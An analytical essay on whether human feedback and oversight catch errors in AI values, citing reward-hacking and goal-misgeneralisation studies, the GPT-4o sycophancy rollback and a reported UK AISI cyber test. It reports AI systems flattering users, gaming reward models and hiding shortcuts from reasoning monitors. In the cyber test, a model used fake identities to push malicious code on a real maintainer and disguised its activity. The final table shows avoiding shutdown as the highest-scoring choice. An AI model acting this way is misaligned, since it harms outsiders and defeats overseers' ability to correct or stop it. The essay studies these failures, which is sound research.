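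The second model correctly predicts what raters will do. Harm comes when developers treat its predictions as a measure of what is good for people and train another model to score highly on them. The new model will learn to write fluent mistakes, and raters will score them as highly as predicted. Yudkowsky expects that an AI which perfectly learned and maximised human ratings would kill the raters. His claim assumes an AI with extreme abilities, but milder versions of the problem don't require them. User ratings have already rewarded flattery in a deployed chatbot.

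Point 18 is about how an AI obtains approval, either by doing what people want or by making them believe that it has. Suppose the assistant buys a £90 train ticket, overlooks one for £60 and tells its owner that it found the cheapest fare. She thanks it, as it predicted. She would also have thanked it if it really had found the cheapest fare, so it can't tell from her reaction whether it did what she wanted or only made her believe that it had.

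Other outcomes cause a reaction only after a long time, or never. If the assistant chooses an insurance policy for its owner that excludes one of her medical conditions, she may be content with it for ten years and discover the problem only when she makes a claim. MIRI's list claims more broadly that people cannot tell from inspecting an advanced AI's output whether its consequences will be good.

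Safety precautions can also remove useful reactions. Merker and colleagues showed people simulated movements because running arbitrary ones on a real arm would have needed a safety filter, which would have let through only acceptable behaviour. They cite work which found that reward models calibrated only on acceptable behaviour give too much reward to behaviour that people reject.

### Predictions that come true because people change

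An AI can also get rid of a prediction error by changing the person instead of its own beliefs. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models people whose preferences change over time, partly because of what an AI does.

In one of their examples, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, and he scores the first one a system shows him at −100. Seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. His running total goes from −100 to 0 to +100, so a system that adds up his scores over three or more steps does best by converting him. If it had predicted that Bob would like conspiracy theories, the prediction would have been false at first and become true once he had seen one.

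Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple cases in which a person can change once and not change back. If the changed person would give higher scores on average than the unchanged person ever could, the system does best over a long enough period by causing the change. For example, if causing the change loses the system 100 points once and then gains it 1 point a day, the gains make up for the loss after 100 days.

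Making the system plan less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait pleases people immediately and loses their trust later, so a system that looks only one step ahead will choose it. Having the system serve a person's original preferences doesn't solve the problem either. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system learns what he likes, it will try to keep him one, even if he later changes his mind.

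"AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions" compares eight rules for deciding which of a person's preferences should count, including those they have at each moment, those they have at the end and those they would have had without the AI. Every rule either allows influence that seems objectionable or is too cautious to be practical. The most cautious rule accepts a policy only if every version of the person likes it at least as much as the AI doing nothing. In one example, the two versions of a person named Bob disagree so completely that this rule allows the AI only to do nothing.

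These examples use invented scores, so they show that the incentive can arise but not how often it does. Carroll and colleagues are cautiously optimistic, because people generally help one another in acceptable ways without a theory of how to treat changing preferences.

Evidence about whole populations is also mostly speculative. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) warns of "preference laundering", in which a system appears to serve a user's wishes while slowly moving them towards its own objectives. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) suggests that optimised AI outputs could increasingly shape the preferences by which people judge them. It adds that real users, who can draw on outside knowledge and penalise fabrication, might resist more than simulated ones.

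*Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes to limit this kind of influence. Developers would compare how a person's preferences develop while using the system to how they would develop under a baseline, then cap both the total difference and the change at any one step. However, someone has to choose the baseline, and *Constructive Alignment* acknowledges that the right choice depends on culture and on the person's stage of development. The AI can't infer the right baseline from the person's current reactions, because the system may already have influenced them.

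### Learning about people without adopting their goals

The objection is right about much of everyday life. People's unexpected reactions will usually correct an AI's value model when the situation is familiar, the results are visible and people feel free to complain. An assistant that mistakenly wakes someone at 5:30 should discover its error within days, and it can start from a sensible guess if it has learned from what people write about early mornings.

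An assistant can learn from a mispredicted human reaction without changing the values it acts on. For example, an assistant might ring an alarm to wake its owner and care only that the owner catches the train. If the owner groans unexpectedly, the assistant will learn to predict the next groan, but it will still have no reason to stop ringing. It may even use what it has learned to ring from across the room, where its owner can't reach the off button.

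Christiano's proposal avoids this outcome only because it starts with an AI that is motivated to defer to people's judgements. Such an AI learns what to do by learning to predict those judgements, but this doesn't give it the motive to defer to them.

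## Laboratory experiments on trained models

Nobody can write down in full what people want, but in a laboratory researchers can choose the true objective. They train a model on incomplete or imperfect information about that objective, then score the model on the objective itself. This lets them see how wrong the model's values are and what feedback would have exposed the error.

### When skill carries over but the goal does not

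In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a simple video game. The agent starts at the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which is the only thing that earns points. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. The rest of each level varied, so the agent couldn't succeed by memorising a route.

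The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agent still got past the obstacles competently, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. This failure, in which an agent keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues an unintended goal, is known as goal misgeneralisation. The reward had been correct throughout, but getting the coin and going to the right-hand end had earned the same points in every training level, so the reward did not distinguish between the two goals.

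In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line in a maze had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in its training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

In the CoinRun experiment, the researchers varied the obstacles but kept the coin in one place, so training tested the agent's skill much more thoroughly than its goal. The result therefore doesn't prove that goals are always harder to learn than skills. When the researchers placed the coin randomly in 2% of the training levels, the agent went for it far more often. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level could cope with coins anywhere. The remedy can be simple, but someone has to realise which two goals the training has failed to separate.

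A theorem by Richens and Everitt, cited in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026), gives a more general reason to expect this difference between skills and goals. It shows that an agent must learn the true causes and effects in its environment to perform well under a wide range of conditions. The theorem doesn't require the agent to have learned the intended goal. For example, an agent that has learned to seek the end of the level instead of the coin still has to be right about the obstacles.

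Further experience might help correct a learned goal even without rewards. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent generalised correctly after it continued learning in the new levels without any information about rewards. The agent could learn from these levels that the coin and the end of the level were now in different places, but not which of the two its designers cared about. The learning method must therefore have included some assumption that favoured the coin.

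### Preferences that survive retraining

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross in small mazes. Twelve agents learned a single goal, and the other 96 had a second stage of training, usually with a different goal. The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first.

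Training had not taught the agents how to choose between two objects, yet their choices were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a score based on some of an agent's choices. For about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of what Langosco and colleagues found with the gem, so it is hard to guess in advance which unintended goal an agent will pick up. However, Brown and Young built a simple model that predicts these preferences well from an agent's training history, at least in their mazes.

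Preferences from the first stage persisted through the second, even when the second goal was unrelated to them. Each maze in the second stage contained only one object. An agent that preferred crosses could still go to a red ring in a maze that had no cross, so its preference never reduced its reward. These are small networks in a toy setting, but companies also train language models in several stages. Retraining a model on new examples may leave an old preference in place if the examples never bring it into conflict with the new goal.

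### When a reward model's score keeps rising

The reward in CoinRun was correct, but the reward for language models is often an estimate, because it comes from a reward model trained on people's ratings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured what happens when training relies heavily on that estimate.

Collecting enough human ratings would have been too expensive, so a large "gold" reward model stood in for people. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller "proxy" reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then optimised a language model's answers for a high proxy score. One method, called best-of-*n*, generates *n* answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. As they applied more optimisation, the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. This is reward-model overoptimisation.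 For best-of-*n*, the gold score followed a simple curve:

gain in gold score = d × (α − β × d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures in nats how far the selected answers differ from the model's usual ones. α reflects how quickly real quality improves at first, and β reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce the gain. The gain peaks when d = α/(2β). If α is 1 and β is 0.25, the gain peaks at 1 when d = 2, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. It returns to zero at d = 4, which corresponds to picking the best of about 24 million. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall.

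The proxy must have had errors other than ordinary random noise to produce this fall. It may, for example, have overrated certain bad answers that turn up more often as the search for high scores continues. If the proxy score had been the gold score plus independent noise, with both following bell curves of the same spread, half of any gain in the proxy score would have been real and the gold score would never have fallen.

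The researchers could tell when the answers began to get worse only from the gold score, not from the proxy score. Proxies with more parameters or more training data did better.

A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), finds the same pattern across training methods and model sizes. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that it also occurs in methods that learn directly from people's preferences without a separate reward model. However, an inaccurate proxy does not always cause a fall. As *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, a proxy that overrates every answer by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks them correctly.

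### Errors that a reward model cannot see

Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, ran a newer experiment of this kind with language models of 1 to 2 billion parameters. They measured true quality with two larger reward models and found that between 41% and 66% of the gain in proxy score had no matching gain in true quality. True quality levelled off instead of collapsing, which they attribute to the standard penalty for drifting too far from the original model.

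The researchers used two proxies that didn't check facts, one built on a Qwen model and one on a Llama model. The Qwen proxy tended to give higher scores to confident, specific answers. The Llama proxy tended to favor answers that looked diligent, such as explanations of how to look something up. The researchers asked the trained models about some 300 made-up studies, laws, towns and other things, and separately asked them 300 ordinary factual questions.

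| Language model | Proxy used in training | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Before this training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen | Llama | 17% | 67% |
| Llama | Before this training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama | Qwen | 100% | 10% |
| Llama | Llama | 30% | 98% |

Each language model therefore learned whichever bad habit its proxy rewarded. A third habit, sycophancy, was about as common after 600 rounds of training as before. Answers that agreed with a user's wrong suggestion received about the same proxy score as answers that didn't, although their true quality was lower by 0.40 to 1.43 standard deviations. This is close to a controlled test of missing feedback, and the error persisted as the argument predicts.

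Wang and colleagues also tested a way to supply the feedback. In some runs they checked a random share of answers against the true score and penalised those that the proxy had overrated. Without checks, AI judges preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's 66.6% of the time. Checking 2% of answers with a heavy penalty raised this only to 67.2%, while checking 20% with a penalty one-tenth as large raised it to 71.4%. Real training has no true score to check against, so people, or some better stand-in for them, would have to check the answers.

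### Which errors in a reward model do harm

Developers usually judge a reward model by its ranking accuracy, which is how often it gives the highest score to the answer people prefer. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) shows that this measure misses much of what matters because it counts every wrong ranking as equally bad.

They analyse the standard way of training language models by reinforcement learning. In a simplified version, the method strengthens the model's tendency to give an answer at a rate of

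probability of the answer × (its reward − the average reward)

A wrong score does little harm if the answer is very unlikely, since the first term is then close to zero. It also does little harm if the answer's score is below average, since training then makes the answer rarer. The harmful errors are high scores for bad answers that the model already gives fairly often.

Some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose an excellent answer is worth 1, a mediocre one 0.8 and all others −1, and that the model being trained gives the excellent answer 1% of the time and the mediocre one 20% of the time. The average reward is −0.62. The tendency towards the mediocre answer grows at a rate of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284, and the tendency towards the excellent one at 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016, so the model can settle on the mediocre answer for a long time. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer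 at −1, only the excellent answer has an above-average reward, and training moves directly towards it. Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved can be arbitrarily long if the excellent answer starts out rare enough.

They then trained four language models with 13 reward models each and used another reward model as the measure of true quality. The correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the true improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. An adjusted measure that ignores many of the harmless errors usually did better but also stayed below 0.4.

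Some errors in a reward model don't need correcting because they have no effect on what a language model learns to do. But a developer can't find the harmful ones just by checking how well the reward model predicts people's choices, because the same error may be harmless for one language model and serious for another that gives the overrated answer more often.

### Teaching examples and teaching reasons

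A developer who knows that a model behaves badly can train it on examples of good behaviour. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic studied how far such corrections generalise. Their tests put Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional situations where it could pursue a goal through blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. It did so 22% of the time on average.

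The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving properly in very similar situations, but the rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. They then generated new examples in which the AI was more likely to discuss its values and the ethics of the situation, and training on these reduced the rate to about 3%. The AI discussed these in its replies to the user, since the hidden reasoning that some models do before answering was turned off.

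The most efficient training data didn't resemble the tests. It consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, such as a chance to reach a reasonable goal by getting around oversight, and the AI gives careful advice. Three million tokens (fragments of text) of this advice worked as well as about 85 million tokens of test-like examples. The model trained on advice also did better in a broader automated audit, whereas training on test-like examples had not reduced misbehaviour in audits that used other situations. Kutasov and colleagues therefore regard training on test-like examples as risky, since it removes the bad behaviour from the test that developers use to detect it.

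One explanation is that examples of good conduct, like the coin at the end of the level, fit more than one goal. An AI that refuses to blackmail an engineer may object to blackmail, or may have learned only to refuse in stories of that kind. An answer that explains why blackmail is wrong fits the first possibility much better than the second. However, the answers with reasons were also better in general. The rate of misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's written statement of how Claude should behave. The experiments don't fully separate the effect of reasons from that of quality.

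At that rewriting step, Claude could already tell, at least roughly, what the constitution asked for, and training on its own corrected answers then changed how it acted. In effect, Anthropic used Claude's value model to correct Claude's operative values. People still wrote the constitution and decided to run the training, though they did not have to write each correction. The results measure the model's conduct in tests, so they do not establish what it now wants. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) later documented four further kinds of failure in leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud.

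### Feedback that hides an error

Feedback can also remove the sign of an error without correcting the error. Google found an example in a run that trained a model's written reasoning directly. The model's error was taking shortcuts, or earning the reward without properly doing the task.

Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). During training, words related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in its solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

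If shortcuts increased in line with the signs of them, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start. The model mentioned about 89 of them at the start and 80 at the end, while the number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46. Someone who counted only the mentions would have concluded that the problem was shrinking. In a comparable run with the reasoning hidden, mentions stayed roughly constant, which is good evidence that training on the reasoning caused the model to leave more shortcuts unmentioned. The run was small and did not contribute to any released model.

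### Looking for the objective inside the model

If a model's behaviour and its written reasoning can both mislead, developers might look for its objective more directly. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested whether this is possible by planting an objective in a model and asking others to find it.

In one experiment, researchers first trained a language model on documents describing flaws in reward models, such as a supposed tendency to overrate recipes containing chocolate. Then they trained it to exploit some of these flaws. The model also exploited others that had appeared only in the documents, which suggests that it had acquired the general objective of doing whatever reward models score highly.

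Four teams that knew nothing about the objective or the training then investigated the model. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the objective. The fourth team could only send the model messages and read its replies, as an outside customer could, and did not find it. The successful teams' methods included searching the training data, provoking the model to behave in revealing ways, and using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's internal activity into parts that people can often interpret.

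It is difficult to say how much access to the model's internals helped, because the fourth team lacked both that access and the training data, which contained documents describing the flaws the model was exploiting. An objective that arose by accident might leave no such documents. Still, the teams discovered the objective without waiting for a user to be harmed and complain, so such an audit can provide feedback that people's ordinary reactions do not.

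The CoinRun agent is a simpler example. Part of its network estimates how much reward to expect from each position. Langosco and colleagues found that, across 950 images, these estimates were much higher at the end of the level, while the presence of a coin made no discernible difference. Anyone who looked at the estimates could have suspected that the agent had learned the wrong goal before seeing it run past a coin.

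But the estimates did not fully predict what the agent would do. They were highest just beside the end wall, which suggests that the agent's goal was to stay next to the wall. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. The part of the network that evaluated positions and the part that chose actions had learned different goals, neither of which was the intended one.

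Inspection can reveal the values an AI acts on earlier than human reactions would, but it can't show that those values are wrong. If the designers of CoinRun had wanted an agent that runs to the end of the level, the same estimates would have been reassuring. The auditing teams also needed some idea of what the model should do before they could treat its focus on reward models as a fault. Auditors who share a mistaken view of what people want could find an objective based on that view and approve it.

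## How value errors came to light in systems in use and under test

Developers of a commercial model can't score it against a true objective. Unlike the teams in the hidden-objectives audit, they also can't assume in advance that its values contain an error, so they depend on someone noticing one. In two well-documented cases, earlier checks missed the problem, but people noticed it within days.

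### GPT-4o, April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, a model it offered through ChatGPT. The new version flattered users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and also included changes to the model's memory and more recent data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

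To illustrate with made-up numbers, suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 3 points above a flattering one, and each of three changes shifts the balance 1.2 points towards flattery. Any one change leaves the honest answer ahead by 1.8 points, but all three together put the flattering answer ahead by 0.6, so training starts to reward it. OpenAI gave no figures for the real changes and said only that user ratings had "likely" amplified the shift.

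Before the launch, OpenAI had three kinds of evidence about how the model behaved:

| Check | What it recorded | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Performance on prepared tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who tried the new version | Users seemed to like it |
| Expert testers | Their impressions after spending time with the model | Some felt that it was slightly off |

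None of OpenAI's required launch checks measured sycophancy, although staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The testers who had doubts mostly described them as concerns about tone and style. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over these testers' impressions and launched the update.

OpenAI finished rolling out the GPT‑4o update on Friday 25 April. It monitored usage and feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday it saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about 24 hours. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company thanked everyone who had spoken up.

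OpenAI then promised to test for sycophancy before launches and to block a launch over bad behaviour even when the metrics look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions early and to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

### Which reactions misled OpenAI and which corrected it

Human reactions helped cause this error and also exposed it. The cause was partly quick ratings of single answers from the people those answers flattered. Someone told that their business plan is brilliant may well press thumbs-up, but would not find out for months whether the praise was deserved.

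The A/B test relied on much the same user reactions as the new training signal, so a model that had learned to earn users' approval was likely to pass. Similarly, the proxy score in Gao and colleagues' experiments kept rising while the answers got worse. The ratings also would not have disproved a model's prediction that users would reward flattery.

People exposed the error by judging the model's general behaviour. The expert testers knew the Model Spec and could compare the model with it. After the launch, users could complain in their own words about a pattern they had seen across many conversations. Such a complaint can reveal a fault that the developer does not measure, whereas a thumbs-down only lowers the score of one answer.

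People still had to decide which reactions to believe. Before the launch, OpenAI had both favourable ratings and unfavourable impressions, and it trusted the ratings. It later called that decision wrong and acknowledged that it was responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly. The complaints persuaded people at OpenAI to replace GPT-4o, but did not themselves retrain the model.

The error was also unusually easy to notice. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, the flattery was visible in ordinary conversation, and many users could compare the new version with the one they had used a few days earlier. If the model had become a little more flattering each month, fewer people might have complained.

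OpenAI's account doesn't show what GPT-4o had learned about people's wishes. It may have learned that they wanted flattery, or it may have learned that they didn't and flattered them anyway. The second case study offers better evidence on this question, because researchers asked the model.

### The UK AI Security Institute's cyber test, July 2026

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organisation, tests what advanced models could do if someone used them for cyberattacks. In July 2026 it asked seven models to find a protected piece of data in a simulated network. It deliberately left them connected to the internet and switched off the developers' filters against dangerous cyber activity.

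UK AISI's *Incident Report* reports that in 10 of the 122 runs, a model went beyond the limits of the test and acted against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code accepted into a real software project and used fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who had nothing to do with the test.

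People outside AISI objected first. A member of the public suspected the code and examined it in a secure environment, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran. It found out on the morning of 28 July, when its general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. It ended every run within an hour of the alert, about three days after the behaviour had begun. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that in several instances only human vigilance had prevented harm.

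A person publicly challenged Mythos 5's code before AISI knew anything was wrong. The model responded by editing its earlier activity to make it look harmless, and it considered adopting a new identity. It treated the objection as an obstacle to its task.

UK AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests. By October 2026, when it published *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, it had tightened its controls on internet access, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its work. These measures make it harder for a model to do harm during a test, but they don't change its values.

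### What Mythos 5 answered when asked

In October, UK AISI published *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), a follow-up in which Järviniemi and colleagues investigated why the model had behaved this way. They reconstructed the worst run in a simulation with no internet access.

A model working on a long task periodically condenses its progress into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They removed wording that described real people as simulated, then added as many as 16 clarifications indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They either let Mythos 5 continue the task from each version or stopped to ask it about the situation.

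With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and fell outside the task, but its behaviour didn't change. Even with all 16 clarifications, it still attacked, or at least prepared to, in all 25 trials. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it still did so in three of 25 trials.

This suggests that Mythos 5's value model was largely correct but its operative values did not follow it. The model could use the information it needed, which was in the summary, to answer a question correctly but not to change course. More facts about the maintainer would not have helped, because it already gave the right answer. The explicit instruction made far more difference than the facts did, so the model did respond to what people told it. But someone has to foresee the harm to write such an instruction, and even then the instruction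 failed in 12% of trials.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison, including some from OpenAI, often attacked in situations where their answers stated that an attack would harm real people. The result depends partly on the question, because when the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap between answers and behaviour in just three models, all made by Anthropic.

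### Other explanations for the gap

The same behaviour can have several causes, as the three explanations for the refused taxi showed. Mythos 5 may have believed at the time that the maintainer was simulated. It often said so, both in the original run and in the experiments. If it did believe this, its mistake was about the world rather than about values.

However, Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers about whether the maintainer was real, and every invalid argument supported the conclusion that the target was simulated, which would have made the attack acceptable. For example, Mythos 5 often saw signs that the maintainer used AI coding tools and concluded that the maintainer must be an AI, though plenty of human programmers use such tools. Less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these arguments, so a lack of ability doesn't explain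 them.

The researchers call this motivated reasoning, and suspect that training rewarded models for reaching whatever conclusions let them finish a task. They could not test this because they had no access to the training data. If they are right, this counts against the premise that a false belief hinders an agent in pursuing its own goals. Believing that the maintainer was simulated did not hinder Mythos 5, since the belief removed a reason to stop.

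A false belief doesn't fully explain the attacks. Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the attacking runs contained any explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. In the rest, the question may never have come up until a researcher asked it. Asking at the start did not fully solve this, because Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the maintainer was simulated as the task went on. Since its answers were only sometimes right, "a correct value model" describes what it could work out when asked more reliably than what it had in mind while attacking.

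The set-up also contributed. The task was hard, nobody had told the models to leave outsiders alone, and faulty instructions in some runs implied that they could succeed only by exceeding their limits. AISI accepts partial responsibility, but notes that some of the misconduct occurred in runs with correct instructions. The follow-up took place in a simulation, and a model that realised this might reasonably have ignored claims that the target was real. Järviniemi and colleagues doubt that this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5, though they rely on the model's written reasoning to judge whether it had realised it was in a simulation.

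### Whether newer models have better values

The researchers also built 100 simulated scenarios to find out how common such attacks are. In each, a model had a cyber task and an opportunity to attack someone unconnected with the task.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it held back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Harmful or outside the task |
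| Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5 | 1% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Harmful or outside the task |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | Harmful or outside the task |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 have the same perfect score, but GPT-5.5 held back mostly because an attack looked difficult, so it might attack if the obstacles were smaller. GPT-6 Astra's score is hard to interpret because in 89% of its runs it stated that its tool results were fabricated.

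Anthropic's newer models did much better than Mythos 5, but they also raised the possibility that they were in an alignment test much more often. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of its runs. Either better values or a better ability to recognise tests could explain the improvement.

In a separate study of the original incident, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had exceeded the test's limits in nine of its 43 runs, and called its conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) compares the two investigations. Both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they compared. Anthropic suggested that improved alignment training may have helped its successors, but AISI could not rule out that they were cautious because they recognised the test.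 AISI's doubt seems justified, at least until someone observes the newer models in situations they don't take for tests.

### Errors missing from the record

People discovered both errors within days, but case reports can't establish that value errors don't last long, because an error that nobody has noticed has no case report. Ten known cases could mean that there were ten errors and people noticed all of them, or that there were 1,000 and people noticed 1%. Known cases also make discovery look faster than it is, since an error that takes ten years to discover is missing from the record for those ten years.

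Errors that annoy someone or set off an alarm are more likely to be recorded. Anyone using ChatGPT could see the flattery, and Mythos 5's activity triggered a security alert. An error that leaves a customer happy with a bad insurance policy is easier to miss, because the customer doesn't complain and no alarm goes off.

Even a deliberate search can miss cases. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 records of cyber tests and reported three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the scan had missed a set of records that included a fourth incident, from January. The company found these records in August while preparing material for METR. It then widened the search to some 481 million records and found no other incidents as serious. AISI also searched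 its own archive, and had covered around 40,000 past records when iTnews published *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

These searches provide much better evidence than waiting for complaints, but they cover only particular kinds of misconduct. Anthropic's larger scan began by looking for signs of internet access, which wouldn't reveal a model that gives people flattering advice. A model's justifications for its actions can also mislead automated monitors. Järviniemi and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that one of its monitors would probably not have flagged an earlier Mythos 5 incident, because the model's invalid reasoning made its actions look legitimate.

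Researchers can't estimate a rate for ordinary use from these cases either. Ten runs out of 122 is about 8%, but that figure comes from one difficult task with the usual safeguards off. To measure how many errors go unnoticed, researchers need to know the total number of errors, which they know when they plant the errors themselves but not when errors arise by accident in ordinary use.

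## Whether human oversight stays informative as the AI learns more

An AI that is never told about its mistakes may conclude that it makes none. The household assistant had a reason to ask its owner about early calls while it was unsure of her wishes, but that reason weakened as it grew more confident. It can become confident either by learning what she wants or by settling on a wrong answer. In the second case, a veto would help her a great deal, but the assistant will see little point in offering her one.

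### What an AI gains by letting a person decide

The off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues puts a number on the reason to defer. A machine proposes an action that is worth U to a person. She knows U. The machine doesn't, but its only goal is to serve her. It can act, switch itself off (worth 0), or wait for her decision. If she never makes mistakes, she allows the action when U is positive and stops it when U is negative, so waiting is worth the larger of U and 0. The machine's expected gain from deferring is

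E[max(U, 0)] − max(E[U], 0)

where the second term is the best it can expect if it chooses alone. This gain is an example of the value of information, which is how much better one expects to choose after learning something than before. It is never negative, and it is positive whenever the machine thinks that U could fall on either side of zero.

*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) retells Stuart Russell's example of an assistant considering an expensive hotel for its user. The assistant thinks the booking could be worth anything from −40 to 60 to her, with every value equally likely, so booking without asking is worth 10 on average. If it asks, there is a 60% chance that she approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average, so asking is worth 0.6 × 30 = 18.

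The gain of 8 depends on her knowing what she wants. If she approved 60% of proposals at random, asking would be worth only 0.6 × 10 = 6, and the assistant would do better to book without asking.

### How learning shrinks the gain

Suppose an AI expects U to be 10, and its uncertainty follows a bell curve. As the AI learns more, the curve narrows and the gain from deferring to a perfect judge falls quickly.

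| Standard deviation of U | Chance that the action is harmful | Gain from deferring |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 31% | 3.96 |
| 10 | 16% | 0.83 |
| 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 2.5 | 0.003% | 0.00002 |

The gain from asking never quite reaches zero, but asking takes up someone's time. If each question carries a penalty of 0.1 points, the AI will stop asking before the standard deviation falls to 5. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, by Garber, Subramani and colleagues, cites earlier work by Freedman and Gleave showing that the original game's main results depend on human feedback carrying no penalty.

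All these gains are the AI's own estimates. Suppose it is now sure that U lies between 5 and 15. It computes a gain of zero, because every value it considers possible is positive. But if U is really −20, her veto would save her 20 points. The AI can therefore estimate that oversight is worthless when it would actually be very informative.

An AI that allows for being wrong does better. Say it expects U to be 10 but keeps a 2% chance that its value model is mistaken and U is −100:

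acting = 0.98 × 10 − 0.02 × 100 = 7.8

deferring = 0.98 × 10 = 9.8

If the person errs at the same rate *e* on good and bad actions, deferring is worth 9.8 − 11.8*e*, which is better than acting only if *e* is below about 17%.

This limit changes as the AI learns. If the chance of a mistaken value model falls from 2% to 0.1%, deferring is worthwhile only if the person errs less than about 1% of the time. But a more capable AI may also take on riskier work. If a mistake would now lose 10,000 points and success would still gain 10, the limit rises to about 50%. So an AI can know people much better than before and still have a strong reason to let them stop it.

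### The problem of fully updated deference

An AI in the off-switch game has to act or defer immediately. A real AI could also delay the decision and study people until it knows what they want. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* explains why this option undermines the case for an off switch.

Suppose an AI believes that people want one of three outcomes, and it starts work on the first. When its programmers try to switch it off, it infers that the first was wrong and considers the other two equally likely. Using invented numbers, suppose the AI earns 100 points for pursuing the right outcome and 0 for the wrong one, while people working without it would earn 60.

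| What the AI does | Expected points |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the two remaining outcomes | 50 |
| Divides its effort between them | 50 |
| Accepts shutdown and leaves the work to people | 60 |
| Avoids shutdown, finds out which outcome people want, and pursues it | 100 |

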